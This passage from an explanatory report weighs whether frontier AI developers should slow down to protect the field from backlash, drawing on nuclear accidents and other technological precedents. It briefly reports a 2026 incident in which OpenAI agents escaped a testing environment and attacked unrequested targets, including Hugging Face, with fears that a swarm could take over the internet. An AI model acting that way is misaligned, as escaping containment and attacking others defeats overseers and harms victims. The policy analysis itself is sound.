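# Proportionate Caution in Frontier AI: Should Developers Slow Down to Protect the Whole Field?

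## What is the argument for slowing down to protect the whole field?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have wide freedom to decide when to release a model, whether to a few users outside the company or to everyone. A bad decision can hurt people. It can also hurt the developer's competitors, because a disaster with one company's model could turn the public and governments against AI as a whole. Some people conclude that developers should train or release models more slowly than would best serve their own interests, to protect the field they all depend on.

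The argument has five premises:

1. A major failure, meaning an accident or misuse of an AI system that causes large, visible harm, is likely enough to matter.
2. A major failure would bring field-wide restrictions: bans, moratoriums or rules that bind all developers, including those that did nothing wrong.
3. Each developer gives too little weight to that shared loss.
4. Slowing down lowers the chance of a major failure.
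5. The delay costs less than the loss it prevents.

All five premises have to be true for the conclusion to follow. For example, even if a disaster were likely and governments were certain to respond with a ban, waiting would be pointless if the model were just as dangerous after the delay.

Field-wide restrictions can be much milder than a ban. Trevor Klee, who wrote an early version of the argument for a forecasting prize, imagined several. In one, a drug cartel uses AI to invent new forms of methamphetamine, US drug enforcement authorities claim jurisdiction over all AI, and even routine development takes months of paperwork. In another, an AI security system keeps a school locked during a shooting, and angry parents win a rule that every AI system must have a human override. Klee thought none of these would end AI development, but enough regulation could make a new model as slow and expensive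 to produce as a new drug.

Public opinion of AI was already poor in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents did not think building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and other polls in which 71% or more opposed one in their own area. People who already feel this way may need little provocation, which makes a harsh response to a major failure more plausible. But restrictions might also come without a disaster. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called the opposition to data centres "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". If anxiety about jobs is enough to bring restrictions, a developer that delayed a model to avoid them will have done so for nothing.

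On this argument, developers give too little weight to the shared loss because each bears only part of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a month of extra testing would cut the chance of a major failure from 2% to 1%, and that half of all major failures lead to field-wide restrictions. The month then lowers the chance of restrictions by half a percentage point. If restrictions would cost the field $500 billion, the month saves the field $2.5 billion on average, which is more than the $1 billion the developer loses in sales. But a developer with a fifth of the business would bear only a fifth of the damage. The month would save that developer $500 million on average, half of what it would lose in sales, so it releases on time.

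Economists call this free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without helping to maintain it. The benefit here is public trust, which rests on the industry's collective reputation, shared by all its members and affected by each member's conduct. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied a related idea, the prisoner's dilemma, to the companies' position that July. In such a dilemma, everyone would do better if all held back, yet each gains by pressing on, whatever the others do.

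### Protecting people and protecting the field

A much simpler reason to be careful is that failures hurt people. Amodei's call for a slowdown rests on this concern. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons to improve models more slowly. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the building of better AI. The second is that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both reasons concern the damage itself, so a reader could accept them and still doubt that governments would respond by restricting every developer.

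The two arguments usually lead to the same advice, but not always. Suppose a company has new driving software that would prevent 200 deaths a year compared with the human drivers it would replace, but there is a 1% chance that a faulty update will kill 50 people in a single night. Someone who counts only deaths on the road would release it at once, because the expected toll of the fault is half a death, while each month of delay would mean about 17 more deaths. Someone who wants to protect the field might well hold it back for more testing, because 50 deaths in one night could get every company's driverless cars taken off the road. A model can also do a lot of harm while posing little danger to the industry, for example by helping fraudsters take small sums from a million people who never learn that AI was involved.

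The gap narrows if the death count also includes the people who would die in ordinary crashes while a ban kept the software off the roads. It does not close, because the danger to the field depends on how visible and frightening a failure is, which may not match the number of victims. Klee treats the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as the turning point for the American nuclear industry, and he points out that nobody died in it.

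### What "slowing down" can mean

People who call for a slowdown may have different measures in mind, one of which is slower training. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), said the purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned. Axios reported that OpenAI had also paused training that summer, after the Hugging Face breach. The paper *Coordinated Pausing* ties such pauses to tests. When a model failed a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop certain research and development, other developers would be notified and stop related work, and everyone would resume only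 after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

A company can slow a model's release without slowing its training. It can keep the finished model in-house for longer or use staged release, which means offering the model first to a few users or with limited functions, then widening access as evidence comes in. If something goes wrong early, the company can withdraw the model. It can't withdraw an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, so nearly all the caution with these models has to come before release.

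A developer can also add safeguards without changing its schedule. It can filter dangerous requests, tighten its security or let outsiders watch its work. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, a team from an outside body that has much the same access as employees and checks whether the company keeps its safety promises. In practice, safeguards and delay are hard to separate. Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which risks require a halt or particular safeguards, and under such a policy a late safeguard delays the model too.

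Each measure works against different failures. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident broke out of an isolated testing environment, so a later release date would not have stopped them. Slower training does nothing about criminals misusing a model already on sale. Testing the premise that slowing down lowers the chance of a major failure therefore requires specifying both the failure and the measure.

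### What "proportionate" adds

Proportionate caution is delay or safeguards scaled to the loss they are expected to prevent, minus their cost. This limits how long a developer should delay. In the example with invented figures, the first month of testing was worth $2.5 billion to the field and cost $1 billion. If a second month would only cut the chance of a major failure from 1% to 0.75%, it would be worth $625 million and cost another $1 billion, so the developer should stop after one month. With a more dangerous model, the same calculation could justify a year of testing.

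This sets the idea apart from the better-known precautionary principle, a rule for handling risks whose size science has not yet settled. The weak form of that principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. It states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. This allows action on incomplete evidence but does not specify how much action to take. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, has a strong form that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

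Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has asked for something close to the strong form in AI. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, he argued that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them. He noted that nuclear power, aviation and medicines already work this way.

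The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong form in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), where he called it "literally paralyzing". He argued that regulating an activity and leaving it alone both create risks, so a rule against creating any risk of harm forbids both. Releasing an AI model may be dangerous, but so may withholding one that would speed up medical research. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. Sunstein described the weak form as quite sensible, though, in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002).

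Sunstein also asked why the strong form appeals to people, and part of his answer applies to the argument for protecting the field. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples, and they focus on a terrible outcome while neglecting its probability. They readily recall Chernobyl and the Hindenburg but not the technologies that stayed in use after bad accidents, so anyone estimating the chance of a shutdown has to look for those cases.

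Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), regulators may act before the science is settled, but their measures must meet several conditions. The measures must not aim at zero risk. They must rest on a comparison of the short- and long-term costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and regulators should consider milder measures that give equal protection. A total ban may be disproportionate in some cases but the only possible response in others. Measures stay in place as long as the evidence remains inadequate and the risk too high, so they end when new knowledge allows it rather than on a set date. A staged release that widens as test results come in follows the same logic, and so does a fixed delay if somebody uses the time to gather evidence.

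Proportionate caution is close to the Commission's approach, but the Commission uses "proportional" differently. It requires measures to be proportional to the level of protection that society has chosen, which it regards as a political choice. It also gives public health more weight than economic considerations. A developer that practises proportionate caution instead makes its own estimate of the loss and includes the industry's lost business in it.

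It also matters who estimates the risk, because a developer eager to release has an incentive to find it small. Noah Sachs's *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011) defends the strong form on related grounds, arguing that firms that carry the burden of proof know they must research the dangers of what they sell. In the EU, makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives already carry that burden, and authorities can extend it to other products case by case but not as a general rule, according to *The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's official summary of EU policy.

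### Who has made the argument about AI

Klee's version of the argument was a forecast that a moderately capable AI system would suffer a highly publicised mishap, or take part in a frightening military action, long before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas. He expected the backlash to delay AGI by decades, so he put the chance of it arriving by 2043 at 2%, compared with the prize organisers' 20%.

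In March 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*. It warned that a single large disaster in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology could destroy public trust in AI and stall innovation, as reactor accidents had done to nuclear power. The full text, carried by Just Security, addresses the US government and does not advise developers on when to release models. It calls for officials with the expertise to test models, a central system for reporting AI incidents, and plans for government and industry to respond together, all under "lightweight oversight". CNAS also wanted to preserve America's lead over China, and a voluntary slowdown would give up some of that lead to protect the rest.

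Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, compared AI to airships in February 2026, the month of his Royal Society prize lecture, *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026). He told *The Guardian* that the Hindenburg disaster of 1937 had left the airship "a dead technology" and that "a similar moment is a real risk for AI". Victor Tangermann, in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, repeated the remark alongside a report in *The Economist* that heads of AI companies had the same fear. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) gave two of Wooldridge's scenarios: a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. He expected such a disaster to happen and blamed the rush to get products to market.

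In his remark about commercial pressure, he comes close to claiming that developers give too little weight to a shared loss. But neither he nor Klee nor CNAS compared the downsides of a delay with the loss it would prevent, so their work makes only part of the case for a developer to wait.

People disagree about whether AI developers should slow down. Some want to slow down so that safety work can catch up, and even Sam Altman of OpenAI, a leading advocate of fast progress, told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", Axios reported. Those who would keep the pace think delay gives up too much, and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has vowed to "accelerate like hell", as quoted by Tangermann. Others hope to learn from a warning shot, a failure small enough to survive and alarming enough to change behaviour or policy. CNAS has since applied the term to OpenAI's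 runaway agents. A fourth group would let government decide, arguing that a company has no mandate to choose how much risk the public should bear. Still others would welcome restrictions. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible and an international deal to slow it down.

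## Have accidents shut down whole technologies before?

People who expect a major failure to bring field-wide restrictions usually point to other technologies, especially nuclear power, as Klee and Just Security both do. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists the damage "an AI Three Mile Island" would do to the industry's collective reputation among the problems that distort AI developers' incentives. Accidents did lasting damage to nuclear power in several countries, but it is harder to establish how much of its decline they caused, because the American industry was already in trouble before Three Mile Island.

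### Nuclear power and Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. Very little radiation escaped. Aytbaev, Grigoriev and colleagues (2020) put the average dose to the 2 million people living nearby at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a typical chest X-ray. Public opinion still turned against building more nuclear plants. *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports a poll from just before the accident in which 53% approved of more plants and 29% were opposed. After the accident, opponents had a majority for the first time.

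American utilities then went about 30 years without starting to build a new reactor, which is why Klee and others date the industry's decline from 1979. But the utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors several years earlier. They ordered about 40 in 1973, 28 in 1974, and only 13 over the next four years. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978.

The reasons were largely economic. Demand for large power stations had grown by 6–7% a year in the 1960s but turned down after the 1973 oil crisis, according to *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013). Inflation and high interest rates hit nuclear plants especially hard, because so much of their cost comes before they sell any electricity. Federal and state regulators ran separate reviews, which lengthened construction, and some plants cost ten times their budgets. The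 industry had also expanded before it had learned to build reliably. One public utility in Washington State tried to build five plants on three sites with three different reactor designs. The project ended in the second-largest municipal bond default in American history, according to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024).

Poberejsky and Gex nonetheless think the accident caused much of the damage. They accept an earlier estimate that 40% of American cancellations came before it, but point out that even more came between 1979 and 1984, and that these cost utilities more. A utility loses far less by cancelling a reactor before construction starts than by abandoning one partway through. Between 1980 and 1984 utilities abandoned 32 reactors under construction, compared with 3 before the accident.

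To estimate the total effect, Poberejsky and Gex used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that stands in for the United States without the accident. They conclude that the country could have had about 200 more reactors today. That estimate is hard to believe, because utilities placed only two orders in 1978, and the reactors then under construction came from a boom that had ended four years earlier. The accident more likely turned a slump into a collapse. It made half-finished plants harder to complete and licences harder to get, so the industry could not recover when interest rates fell.

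After the Three Mile Island accident, no federal law banned new reactors in the United States, although some states passed bans, as California had already done in 1976. The clearest political decision came in Sweden, where the government called a referendum after the accident and then resolved to phase out nuclear power by 2010. Csereklyei cites research by the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, who found that Sweden would not have held the referendum without the accident, and that the parties' short-term interests shaped it. Sweden still loaded fuel into new reactors afterwards, and it never completed the phase-out.

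### Where the 72% and 90% figures come from

Just Security's article about AI reports that Three Mile Island was associated with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide, and that countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before. Others who compare AI with nuclear power often repeat these figures. The article cites no study for either figure, but the most likely source is Fuhrmann's *Splitting Atoms* (2012), which analysed plant construction in 129 countries from 1965 to 2000. Fuhrmann concluded that major accidents make countries substantially less likely to build reactors, especially democracies and countries that have not built any before.

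Fuhrmann used a logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether a country builds. In such a model, each accident is a variable that switches from 0 to 1 when the accident happens. The estimate for that variable also includes the effects of other lasting changes from about the same time, unless other variables account for them. Fuhrmann also tested economic development, energy security and several other influences, but these would not fully capture the high interest rates and rising construction costs of the 1970s. A 72% fall in the probability that a country builds also doesn't mean a 72% fall in the number of reactors, because a country that cuts its programme from ten new reactors to one still counts as building.

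Csereklyei reached a different conclusion about Three Mile Island. She measured the capacity of reactors under construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, and found that Chernobyl reduced it worldwide but Three Mile Island did not. Construction starts around the world had already begun to fall significantly in 1977. In some regions the effect of Chernobyl wore off after ten to thirty years. Her measure also has a weakness, because a reactor can stay under construction for a decade, so the total responds slowly when fewer new projects start.

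Her results also count against a purely economic explanation. Across the 31 countries, she found no significant effect of interest rates, inflation or national income on construction. Costs seem to explain the American decline better than the global one. Chernobyl had an effect in both studies, but the 72% figure for Three Mile Island is not robust enough to apply to AI.

### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was a much worse accident. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and fallout reached much of Europe. The emergency response and later decontamination involved more than 500,000 people and cost about $68 billion. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed all four of its plants. Finland stopped building reactors but began again in 2005.

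*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) gives the largest estimate of Chernobyl's effect on the industry. It compares the yearly growth in the number of operating reactors before and after 1986 in the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear plant. Growth fell by about 0.3 reactors per country per year, which over 34 countries and 38 years adds up to 389 fewer operating reactors. Democracies account for almost all of that shortfall. In the other 19 countries, which include China, Russia and South Korea, the simplest comparison shows no fall, although versions that adjust for income or for each country's own trend show a modest one.

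Makarin and colleagues then estimated the deaths from the coal and gas that countries burned instead. Satellite data from 2001 onwards show that the air in the nearest city becomes cleaner after a nuclear plant opens. They converted that improvement into life expectancy and estimated that each plant saves about 816,000 years of life. By this estimate, the missing plants would have saved 318 million years of life, 141 million of them in the United States.

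They describe the paper as preliminary and warn readers not to take the number literally, partly because the pollution data begin 15 years after the accident. They also could not estimate how many lives were saved by having fewer reactors that might melt down. They do not mention another flaw, that the calculation multiplies a number of reactors by a benefit per plant, even though many plants have several reactors.

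A bigger problem for working out what the accident caused is that Makarin and colleagues counted reactors in operation, and a reactor typically starts operating about a decade after a utility orders it. The American reactors that opened in the 1980s came from orders that utilities had placed by 1973, and no more were on the way after those. The number of American reactors kept rising after Three Mile Island and levelled off after Chernobyl, which Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) takes to mean that Chernobyl ended nuclear construction in the United States, but the number would have stopped growing at about that time even without the accident.

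The study is more convincing on how an accident turns into policy. After Chernobyl, American fossil fuel companies raised their campaign donations by about 40% relative to other firms. Politicians who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, mainly on close votes. Before the accident, the money had no such effect. In Britain, members of parliament whose campaigns the miners' unions had sponsored began giving many more speeches against nuclear energy, but not more about public health or clean air. Fear of radiation was widespread, and the nuclear industry's competitors took advantage of it.

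### Fukushima

The clearest example of a field-wide restriction in nuclear power came after March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. Japan took all its reactors offline within 14 months, including those the tsunami had not touched. Two ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, but no others restarted until August 2015, when the first reactor reopened under new safety rules. By the end of 2025, 14 were back in operation, compared with 54 before the accident.

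Japan imported fossil fuels to replace the lost nuclear power, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that the higher prices led to at least 1,280 extra deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities from 2011 to 2014, mostly because people heated their homes less in very cold weather. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national total was over 4,500. The economists compared deaths in equally cold weather at higher and lower prices. They could do this because prices rose at different times in different regions, and rose most in those that had relied heavily on nuclear power.

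By comparison, Fukushima's radiation will eventually kill 130 people, according to a projection that Neidell and colleagues cite. That figure leaves out the many old and sick people who died during and after the evacuation. In a shorter summary of their work, Neidell and colleagues give an estimate of 1,232 such deaths. Adding them brings the accident's toll to about 1,360, slightly more than the extra deaths in the 21 cities but still well below the national estimate.

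Germany reacted more strongly than most countries that had suffered no accident. It closed eight of its 17 reactors immediately and decided to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the consequences up to 2017. They trained a machine learning model on hourly records of how German power plants respond to demand, fuel prices and weather, then used it to predict each plant's output with and without the closures. Nuclear output averaged 53 terawatt-hours a year less than it would have without the closures, a 38% reduction. Coal plants made up most of the difference, and the extra air pollution killed an estimated 1,100 people a year.

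Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at $12 billion a year in their 2019 paper and at €3 billion to €8 billion a year in the 2022 version. Both estimates are far higher than the benefit they calculated from a lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste, which was about $0.2 billion a year under their central assumption. Even so, more than 81% of Germans surveyed in 2015 supported the phase-out.

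Fukushima was only one cause of the German closures. Many voters had opposed nuclear power since the 1970s, and more than a decade before the accident, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had arranged to close every reactor by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government had only just extended the lives of the newest reactors into the 2030s when the accident happened, and it reversed that decision within days.

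These studies show that a shutdown can kill more people than the accident that caused it. If a major AI failure were likely to end the use of something equally valuable, preventing that failure would be worth much more than the direct damage avoided. But the number of deaths from a shutdown depends on what people use instead. Coal is unusually deadly, and whatever replaced a restricted AI model might not be.

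Nuclear power has survived its accidents. After two decades of fast growth, the number of operating reactors worldwide barely rose, from 420 in 1989 to 443 in 2019, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. More than 80 are now under construction, according to AEI's *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*, though none in the United States. The American regulator approved two new reactors in Georgia less than a year after Fukushima, but their estimated cost rose from $14 billion to $23 billion during construction. Two South Carolina utilities abandoned a similar pair in 2017. Aytbaev and colleagues describe high cost, rather than public opposition, as the main limit on American nuclear power today.

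### Airships, gene therapy, airliners and robotaxis

The airship, which Wooldridge chose for his comparison, comes closest to a technology ended by one accident. On 6 May 1937, the German airship Hindenburg caught fire in front of newsreel cameras while landing in New Jersey, and 36 people died. Hydrogen airships never carried paying passengers across an ocean again. But large airships were already failing. Britain gave up on them after the R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people. The US Navy lost 73 men when the Akron went down in 1933, even though it used helium, which doesn't burn. By 1939, Pan American was flying passengers across the Atlantic in little more than a day, while the Hindenburg had needed two or three. The fire probably hastened the end of airship travel by a few years.

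Gene therapy recovered after a long setback. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a virus carrying a corrected gene. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted human trials at the university's gene therapy institute and tightened its oversight of trials elsewhere. In 2003 it suspended 27 more trials after children in a French study developed leukaemia. The FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until December 2017.

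Fear and stricter rules explain only part of those 18 years. Researchers also needed safer viruses to carry the genes, which took years to find. James Wilson, who had led the Gelsinger trial, ran the laboratory that discovered several of those used today. The death slowed research by him and others, but it also changed what they worked on.

Gene therapy already had approved products and paying patients when more patients died in 2025. Two teenage boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, a gene therapy made by Sarepta, and an adult died in a trial of another Sarepta treatment. In July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta at first refused, then stopped for about a week, until the FDA let it resume shipments for boys who could still walk. The FDA later narrowed the approval and required its most serious warning on the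 label. Other companies' gene therapies stayed on the market.

Regulators were similarly selective with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor had led new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators grounded the model everywhere, for 20 months in the United States and nearly four years in China, but let other airliners keep flying, including older 737s. In December 2020 the US Congress placed a mild restriction on all manufacturers by tightening the certification of new aircraft.

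Robotaxis are the closest of these cases to frontier AI, since they also run on machine learning and a few well-funded companies dominate the business. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The state's governor suspended Uber's tests but no other company's. Toyota and Nvidia paused theirs voluntarily. Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, kept testing and launched a paid service near Phoenix nine months later. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

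In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits, accusing the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise stopped its cars across the country, and General Motors ended its funding for robotaxis a year later. California left Waymo's permits in place. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Federal agencies opened investigations, but the service continued, and in February Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

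| Accident | Direct harm | Who faced restrictions | For how long | Substitute | Did the field recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No known deaths | All American reactors, through stricter rules but no national ban | About 30 years without a new start | Coal and gas | Not in the US, where costs also rose |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths, plus later cancers | Whole industries in some countries, such as Italy | Decades in Italy, about 20 years in Finland | Coal and gas | Partly, with most growth in Asia |
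| Fukushima, 2011 | 130 projected radiation deaths, about 1,232 from evacuation | All reactors in Japan and Germany | About four years or more for nearly all reactors in Japan, permanently in Germany | Imported fuel in Japan, mainly coal in Germany | Partly in Japan, not in Germany |
| Hindenburg, 1937 | 36 deaths | Nobody by general ban, but passenger service ended | Permanently | Aeroplanes | No |
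| Gelsinger, 1999 | 1 death | One institute's trials, then stricter oversight for all | 18 years to the first US approval for an inherited disease | Often none | Yes |
| Sarepta, 2025 | 3 deaths | One company | About a week, then a narrower approval | Few | It was barely interrupted |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 deaths | One aircraft model | 20 months in the US | Other airliners | Yes |
| Uber, 2018 | 1 death | One company | Nine months until Uber resumed tests | Human drivers, other robotaxis | Yes |
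| Cruise, 2023 | 1 serious injury | One company | Cruise never resumed its driverless service | Human drivers, other robotaxis | Yes, led by Waymo |

### Why the reactions differed

The number of deaths explains very little about whether an accident shuts down a technology. Three Mile Island killed nobody and helped to stop the nuclear power industry, while the two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people and had little effect on aviation as a whole. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the American psychologist Paul Slovic, offers an explanation. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate 81 hazards on characteristics such as controllability, familiarity and deadliness. Two qualities accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. The first was dread, which was high for hazards that people saw as uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair to those at risk. The second was how unknown a hazard seemed,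 which was high for those that were new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored very high on both.

Slovic argued that an accident also has a signal value, meaning how much people think they can learn from it about what might happen next. A train crash can kill many people without changing many minds about trains, because people already understand them. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign that experts don't have the technology under control.

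This fits the contrast between nuclear power and aviation. It fits robotaxis and gene therapy less well, since both were new, poorly understood and potentially alarming, yet faced mostly narrow restrictions. One reason may be that an accident can also signal a problem with a single company. Investigators traced the 737 MAX crashes to one model's software, and California's complaint against Cruise was largely about its honesty. In each case, regulators could stop the model or company at fault and let the others continue. After Fukushima, the German government had no reactor model or company at home to blame, so it closed the oldest reactors and then set dates for closing the others.

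Slovic's theory also concerns what people feel, and governments do not always act on that. In *After Disaster* (1997), the American political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters affect policy. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or suggests that greater harm could follow, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Such events push an issue up the political agenda, but the result depends heavily on whether organised groups are ready to use the attention, and on what they want. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed a law on oil pollution the following year.

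The donations and speeches that Makarin and colleagues documented look much like what Birkland described. In gene therapy, by contrast, the families of people with fatal inherited diseases wanted trials to continue, and no rival industry stood to gain from stopping them. But organised opposition isn't always enough to shut down a technology. San Francisco's fire chief and many of its taxi drivers had been campaigning against robotaxis for months before the Cruise accident, and Waymo still kept its permits.

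The availability of substitutes also matters, but it doesn't explain every case. Governments could replace nuclear plants with coal, and travellers could give up airships for something faster, but many patients who needed gene therapy had no alternative. Robotaxis are an exception, because they survived even though human drivers could have replaced all of them overnight. It probably helped that the industry was small and that Waymo had a better safety record than the companies that failed.

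The cases are too few and too different to show how much each factor contributed. They suggest that an AI failure would be more dangerous to the whole field if people blamed it on advanced models in general than if they could blame one company's carelessness. People might see a model escaping its developer's control as a problem with all advanced models. If an AI company hid evidence from regulators, as California accused Cruise of doing, the damage might be mostly limited to that company.

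### Why famous disasters mislead

People who look for precedents tend to start with the disasters they remember, and they remember some of them because of what followed. There have been more reactor meltdowns than the three that Makarin and colleagues count (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima). In 1966 part of the core melted at Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, and American utilities placed most of their reactor orders in the eight years that followed. In 1969 the core of an experimental reactor at Lucens, Switzerland, partly melted, and Csereklyei found no worldwide effect on reactor construction.

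In 1985, six years after the Three Mile Island accident, there was a near miss at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor nearly identical to those at Three Mile Island. Few people outside the industry have heard of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* recounts that a pump failed at 1:35 in the morning, and over the next twenty minutes twelve separate pieces of equipment malfunctioned while the reactor heated up. The operators got cooling water flowing again in time.

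An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose 100 serious accidents happen across many technologies and 5 lead to shutdowns. People remember all 5 of those, but only 5 of the other 95. Someone who lists the remembered accidents will find that half ended in a shutdown, when the true rate was one in twenty.

Adding every obscure accident to the list would cause the opposite problem and make shutdowns look too rare, since governments don't restrict an industry over accidents they never hear about. The argument for caution concerns large, visible failures, so a fair sample would include accidents that killed many people or filled the newspapers at the time, regardless of what followed. That includes the collision of two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people, and the gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984, which killed thousands. Both led to new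 safety rules, but neither came close to ending air travel or the chemical industry.

Memory can also mislead in the other direction. If a government restricts a technology early, after a small accident or none, the technology may never grow large enough to have a famous disaster, so it will be missing from lists of such cases. Histories also leave out the accidents that careful companies prevented. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants, and nobody knows how many meltdowns it prevented. Nuclear power, airships, gene therapy, the 737 MAX and robotaxis are all famous cases, so the share of them that recovered is not a reliable estimate of AI's chances of recovering from an accident.

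## Why would one company's failure hurt its rivals?

California let Waymo keep driving after the Cruise accident, but after Fukushima, Germany closed reactors whose owners had done nothing wrong. The argument for protecting the field assumes that a major AI failure would be more like Fukushima. If it harmed only the company responsible, its rivals would have no shared loss to prevent.

### How a whole group gets a bad name

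The usual explanation for damage to innocent firms is collective reputation. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, the economist Jean Tirole (1993) built what he believed to be the first formal model of it. In his model, some sellers are always honest, some always cheat, and opportunists cheat when it pays. Because past cheating doesn't always come to light, a buyer who sees a clean record still has to rely partly on how sellers in general have behaved.

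Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 sellers include 40 honest ones, 10 cheats and 50 opportunists, and that buyers discover half of those who cheat. While the opportunists behave well, 95 sellers look clean and 90 of them are, so a buyer can be about 95% sure of a seller with a clean record. If all the opportunists then cheat, 70 sellers look clean but only 40 are, and the buyer's confidence drops to 57%. A buyer who wants to be 80% sure will now turn away every seller, including the 40 honest ones, whose behavior has not changed.

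The damage can outlast the people who caused it. In Tirole's example, a brief period of very profitable cheating leaves many sellers with records they can't repair, so they keep cheating. Newcomers have clean records, but buyers can't tell them from old cheats who were never caught. If honesty won't earn newcomers any trust for years, they may cheat too, and the next newcomers meet the same suspicion. They suffer, in Tirole's (1996) words, from "an original sin of their elders". A short crackdown doesn't help in this example, because buyers trust sellers again only after a long period of good behaviour.

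All of this depends on buyers having some information, but not too much. If they could see every seller's record perfectly, they would ignore the group's reputation, and no seller would gain by behaving well if buyers could see nothing. Frontier AI fits the model only in part. It has a few famous developers rather than many anonymous sellers, and customers can compare their products, but outsiders have a much harder time seeing how carefully each company guards against rare disasters.

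Tirole wrote about corrupt officials and about workers within a firm. Management researchers later extended the idea to industries and noticed that rivals can also suffer for reasons other than reputation. A government may treat all firms alike because one rule is simpler to write or because it doesn't know which firms to blame. According to Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), the US government couldn't work out which firms had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee for the clean-up.

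### Why each firm does too little

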